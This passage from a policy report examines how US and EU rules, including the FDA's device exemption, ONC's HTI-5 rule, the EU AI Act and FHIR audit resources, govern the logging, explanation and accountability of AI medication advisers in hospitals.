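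Another example in the guidance fails because the software suggests follow-up after a mammogram without showing the doctor the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". This criterion comes close to requiring that explanations be faithful. A rule engine can list these variables exactly, but a language model's list may omit what actually changed the answer. The guidance suggests usability tests in some cases, but not removing a piece of evidence and rerunning the system to see whether the answer changes.

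Some of the research systems described earlier would probably be devices if a company sold them. Decision2Care works in emergency and intensive care, where many decisions are urgent. DeepRare analyses genetic variants when it has sequencing data, and genetic sequences count as patterns under the guidance's first criterion. BAR may be treated more leniently because its predictions run from 30 days to a year. The guidance is lenient towards some long-range predictions of heart disease but treats a prediction for the next 24 hours as a device function.

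### When the software is a device

The FDA has not decided how it will evaluate devices built on generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on the subject, which *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes as neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA's paper contains 26 questions, some about agents, and the comment period closed on 19 October.

According to the law firm Katten, the paper would set requirements based on how serious the clinical use is and how independently the device acts. Developers would first test a device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical use, an approach loosely modelled on physician training. After release, they might have to monitor both their product and the general-purpose model it runs on. The benchmark and clinical tests would provide evidence of correctness, which the exemption for reviewable software doesn't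 require.

The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that no medical device now on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. If so, the language-model advisers that US doctors already use have not gone through device review for that function.

### The disclosure rule that ends on 28 December

A second set of US rules applies to electronic health record software, which the health information technology office, ONC, certifies. Hospitals need certified products to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule, lists among them the tool's developer and funder, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, its performance in validation, and the plan for monitoring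 it. ONC calls this set of attributes the AI "model card". Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

ONC proposed dropping these requirements in December 2025 and has now done so in a final rule known as HTI-5. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress, ONC published the rule on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December. The old duties therefore remain in force for a few more weeks.

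According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC justified the change by arguing that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance was costly enough to discourage investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Most public comments on this part opposed the change. Some argued that low use at the bedside was the wrong measure because the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety.

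The objection is persuasive. Leaving safety to the FDA also creates a gap, because a tool that passes the four-part test is outside the FDA's device rules. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the rule against discrimination is the only federal protection left for such a tool, and that rule doesn't require advice about metformin to be correct.

The loss is smaller for someone who wants to audit a single recommendation, because a model card describes the whole tool. A pharmacist could have learned from it how the developer validated the system, but not which edge led to the advice in March or whether that edge came from an old label.

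The final rule keeps the requirements for security logs. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria, and Holland & Knight (2026) list audit reports among them. The final version removes 14 and keeps every privacy and security requirement, according to the investment newsletter article *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026). Certified software must therefore still be able to report who opened or changed a patient's record. Such a report can show that an agent read the creatinine result, but not how the agent interpreted it.

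### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Medical software usually enters this group through Article 6(1), which covers AI that is a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if that product needs an outside assessment before sale. The medical device regulation is one of those laws, and it puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a class that needs such an assessment. It has no exemption for advice that a doctor can review, so the metformin adviser could be high-risk in the EU even if it is exempt in the United States.

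Annex III of the Act also lists uses that are high-risk in themselves, including emergency patient triage.

The main duties relevant to an audit trail are these:

- **Logging (Article 12).** The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The events must help people identify risks, monitor the system after sale and oversee its operation.
- **Information (Article 13).** Hospitals must be able to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. They must cover the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable".
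- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop it.
- **Accuracy (Article 15).** The system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and the instructions must declare it.

Article 12 states what the logs are for, but prescribes their minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. It does not explicitly require developers of medical systems to store the text of each query or the graph edges that the system discarded. A log of sessions, errors and software versions might be enough to monitor a product, but not enough for a pharmacist to find where the words "below 30" disappeared. Technical standards may settle how much detail developers need to record.

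Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for systems listed in Annex III. The Act does not give this right to a patient whose doctor follows the output of a medical device that is high-risk under Article 6(1).

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates.

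| Route to high-risk status | Medical example | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III | Emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 6(1), regulated products | Treatment adviser that is a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment seems to change developers' deadlines more than their duties. AI Tech Connect reported that, under the provisional agreement, high-risk systems would need the same documentation, logging and oversight as before. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists a mechanism for sector-specific relief among the changes, so the duties for medical devices could still become lighter before 2028.

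### What FHIR can record

Neither US nor EU law prescribes a format for an agent's log. The most likely format is Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), the leading standard for exchanging health data, which the standards organisation HL7 maintains. In the HTI-5 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC plans to base its future certification requirements on FHIR. ONC also mentions combining FHIR with the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to outside data.

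FHIR divides health data into units called resources, such as a laboratory observation or a prescription. Two types of resource are meant for histories.

**Provenance** describes how a resource came to be. It records the resource, the time, the people or software responsible, and the material they used. It can also hold a digital signature. HL7 based it on the W3C's PROV vocabulary. For the metformin advice, a Provenance resource could identify the stored recommendation, the software that wrote it, and the eGFR result and drug label that the software used.

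**AuditEvent**, used mainly for security, records who did what to which data, when, from where and whether it succeeded. Unlike Provenance, it covers events that create nothing, such as reading a chart. For example, it could record that an agent searched the patient's results at 10:02 and that the search failed.

Both types suit actions on a patient's record better than the intermediate work of an agent.

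| Part of the agent's work | Place in FHIR without an extension |
|---|---|
| Patient data used | Provenance, as a source |
| Text of a query | AuditEvent has a field for it |
| Version of the software | In the description of the device named as responsible |
| Cited graph edge | An identifier only, since FHIR has no resource type for an edge |
| Link from one sentence to one edge | None, because Provenance points to a whole resource |
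| Edges retrieved and then discarded, with reasons | No dedicated field |
| Messages between agents | No dedicated field |
| Prompts, model settings and probabilities | No dedicated field |

HL7 publishes an extension that lets Provenance point to one element of a resource, which helps trace single sentences if the system stores each sentence as an element. AuditEvent also accepts arbitrary name-value pairs, so a developer could record almost anything there. But two developers would probably choose different names, so an auditor's software could not compare their logs.

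A practical solution is to keep the full agent log in a separate store and put the log's identifier in the Provenance resource. The hospital then has to preserve both. As with PROV, a valid record can still be wrong, for example by naming the metformin label as a source when the model never used it.

### Retention, privacy and lawsuits

Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act require both the developers of high-risk systems and the organisations that use those systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for medicine. If a pharmacist asked in December about wrong advice a system gave in March, a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period would already have deleted the record.

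In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. It also requires them to keep certain security documentation for six years, but that period doesn't clearly apply to raw activity logs. State laws set most retention periods for the medical record itself, and it isn't obvious that an agent's discarded graph edges and draft answers belong to that record.

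Keeping logs for longer increases the risk to patients' privacy. A log complete enough to reconstruct the metformin advice contains the patient's diagnoses, laboratory values and medicines, often copied into several messages between agents. European data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when the purpose ends. A hospital can store references to laboratory results instead of copies, but it must then preserve the values as they stood at the time of the advice, because someone may later correct the chart.

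Lawyers can use these logs as evidence. In malpractice cases such as *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), New York courts have ordered hospitals to hand over the audit trail of a patient's record. An agent's log could show that a doctor accepted advice within seconds without opening the source, or that the source supported the advice and the doctor acted reasonably.

The EU's new product liability directive gives developers a reason to keep good logs. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person has a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer does not, the court presumes that the product was defective, although the developer can try to rebut this.

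### What each rule asks for

| Rule or standard | Record of the case | Explanation | Capacity for review | Evidence of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption, fourth criterion | No | Basis of the recommendation | Yes | Guidance recommends a summary of validation, with no FDA review |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, contents mostly open | Instructions, and explanation of output where applicable | Yes | Yes, for the system as a whole |
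| ONC source attributes, until 28 December 2026 | No | Of the tool, not the case | For the tool only | Disclosure of test results, with no minimum score |
| ONC audit reports and HIPAA | Activity involving patient data | No | No | No |
| FHIR Provenance and AuditEvent | A format for records | No | No | No |

Only the AI Act requires all four. The evidence of correctness it requires covers the system's general performance, so the advice to stop metformin could still be wrong even if the developer complied fully.

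### Should the law rely on the clinician?

Letting clinicians do the checking has several advantages. A doctor knows things about a patient that a regulator reviewing a product cannot, such as that the patient has a contrast scan on Thursday. Graphs and guidelines change often, and reviewing every update in advance would leave doctors with older information. The exemption also gives developers a reason to show their sources, since software that hides them is more likely to face device regulation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), an industry submission, warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful tools and asks the FDA to make clinician oversight central to their design.

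*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Providers have an obvious interest in this position, as the Chamber's members do in lighter rules, but the argument is sound for errors that one doctor can't see. If an outdated edge in the knowledge graph affects 500 patients in 40 hospitals, each doctor sees only a few odd recommendations, while the developer can find the edge and correct it for everyone.

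The two US agencies also make assumptions about clinicians that are hard to reconcile. ONC dropped the model card partly because clinicians rarely opened it. The FDA's exemption depends on whether clinicians can review similar information about methods and validation, along with the sources for the specific case. Clinicians may well be more willing to open a source about their own patient than a description of the software. But the CORA study showed that opening a source doesn't reliably protect them from wrong advice.

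Clinicians can compare the advice with its source and the patient's chart, but they have no time between appointments to audit the graph or test whether the cited edge determined the answer.

Hospitals can fill part of this gap themselves. Nonalgorithmic recommends that they write the 31 attributes into purchase contracts, ask for them again with each model update, monitor performance locally, and record the alerts and outputs that staff override. A contract for a graph agent could also require the graph version, the text of each query and the discarded edges.

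Medicare's WISeR pilot, in which AI helps decide whether Medicare will pay for a treatment, shows the value of recording human decisions. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and the share rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians approved about 58 percent of the requests that the AI had not. Without a record of both decisions, nobody would have known how often they differed, although the figures don't show which was right in each case.
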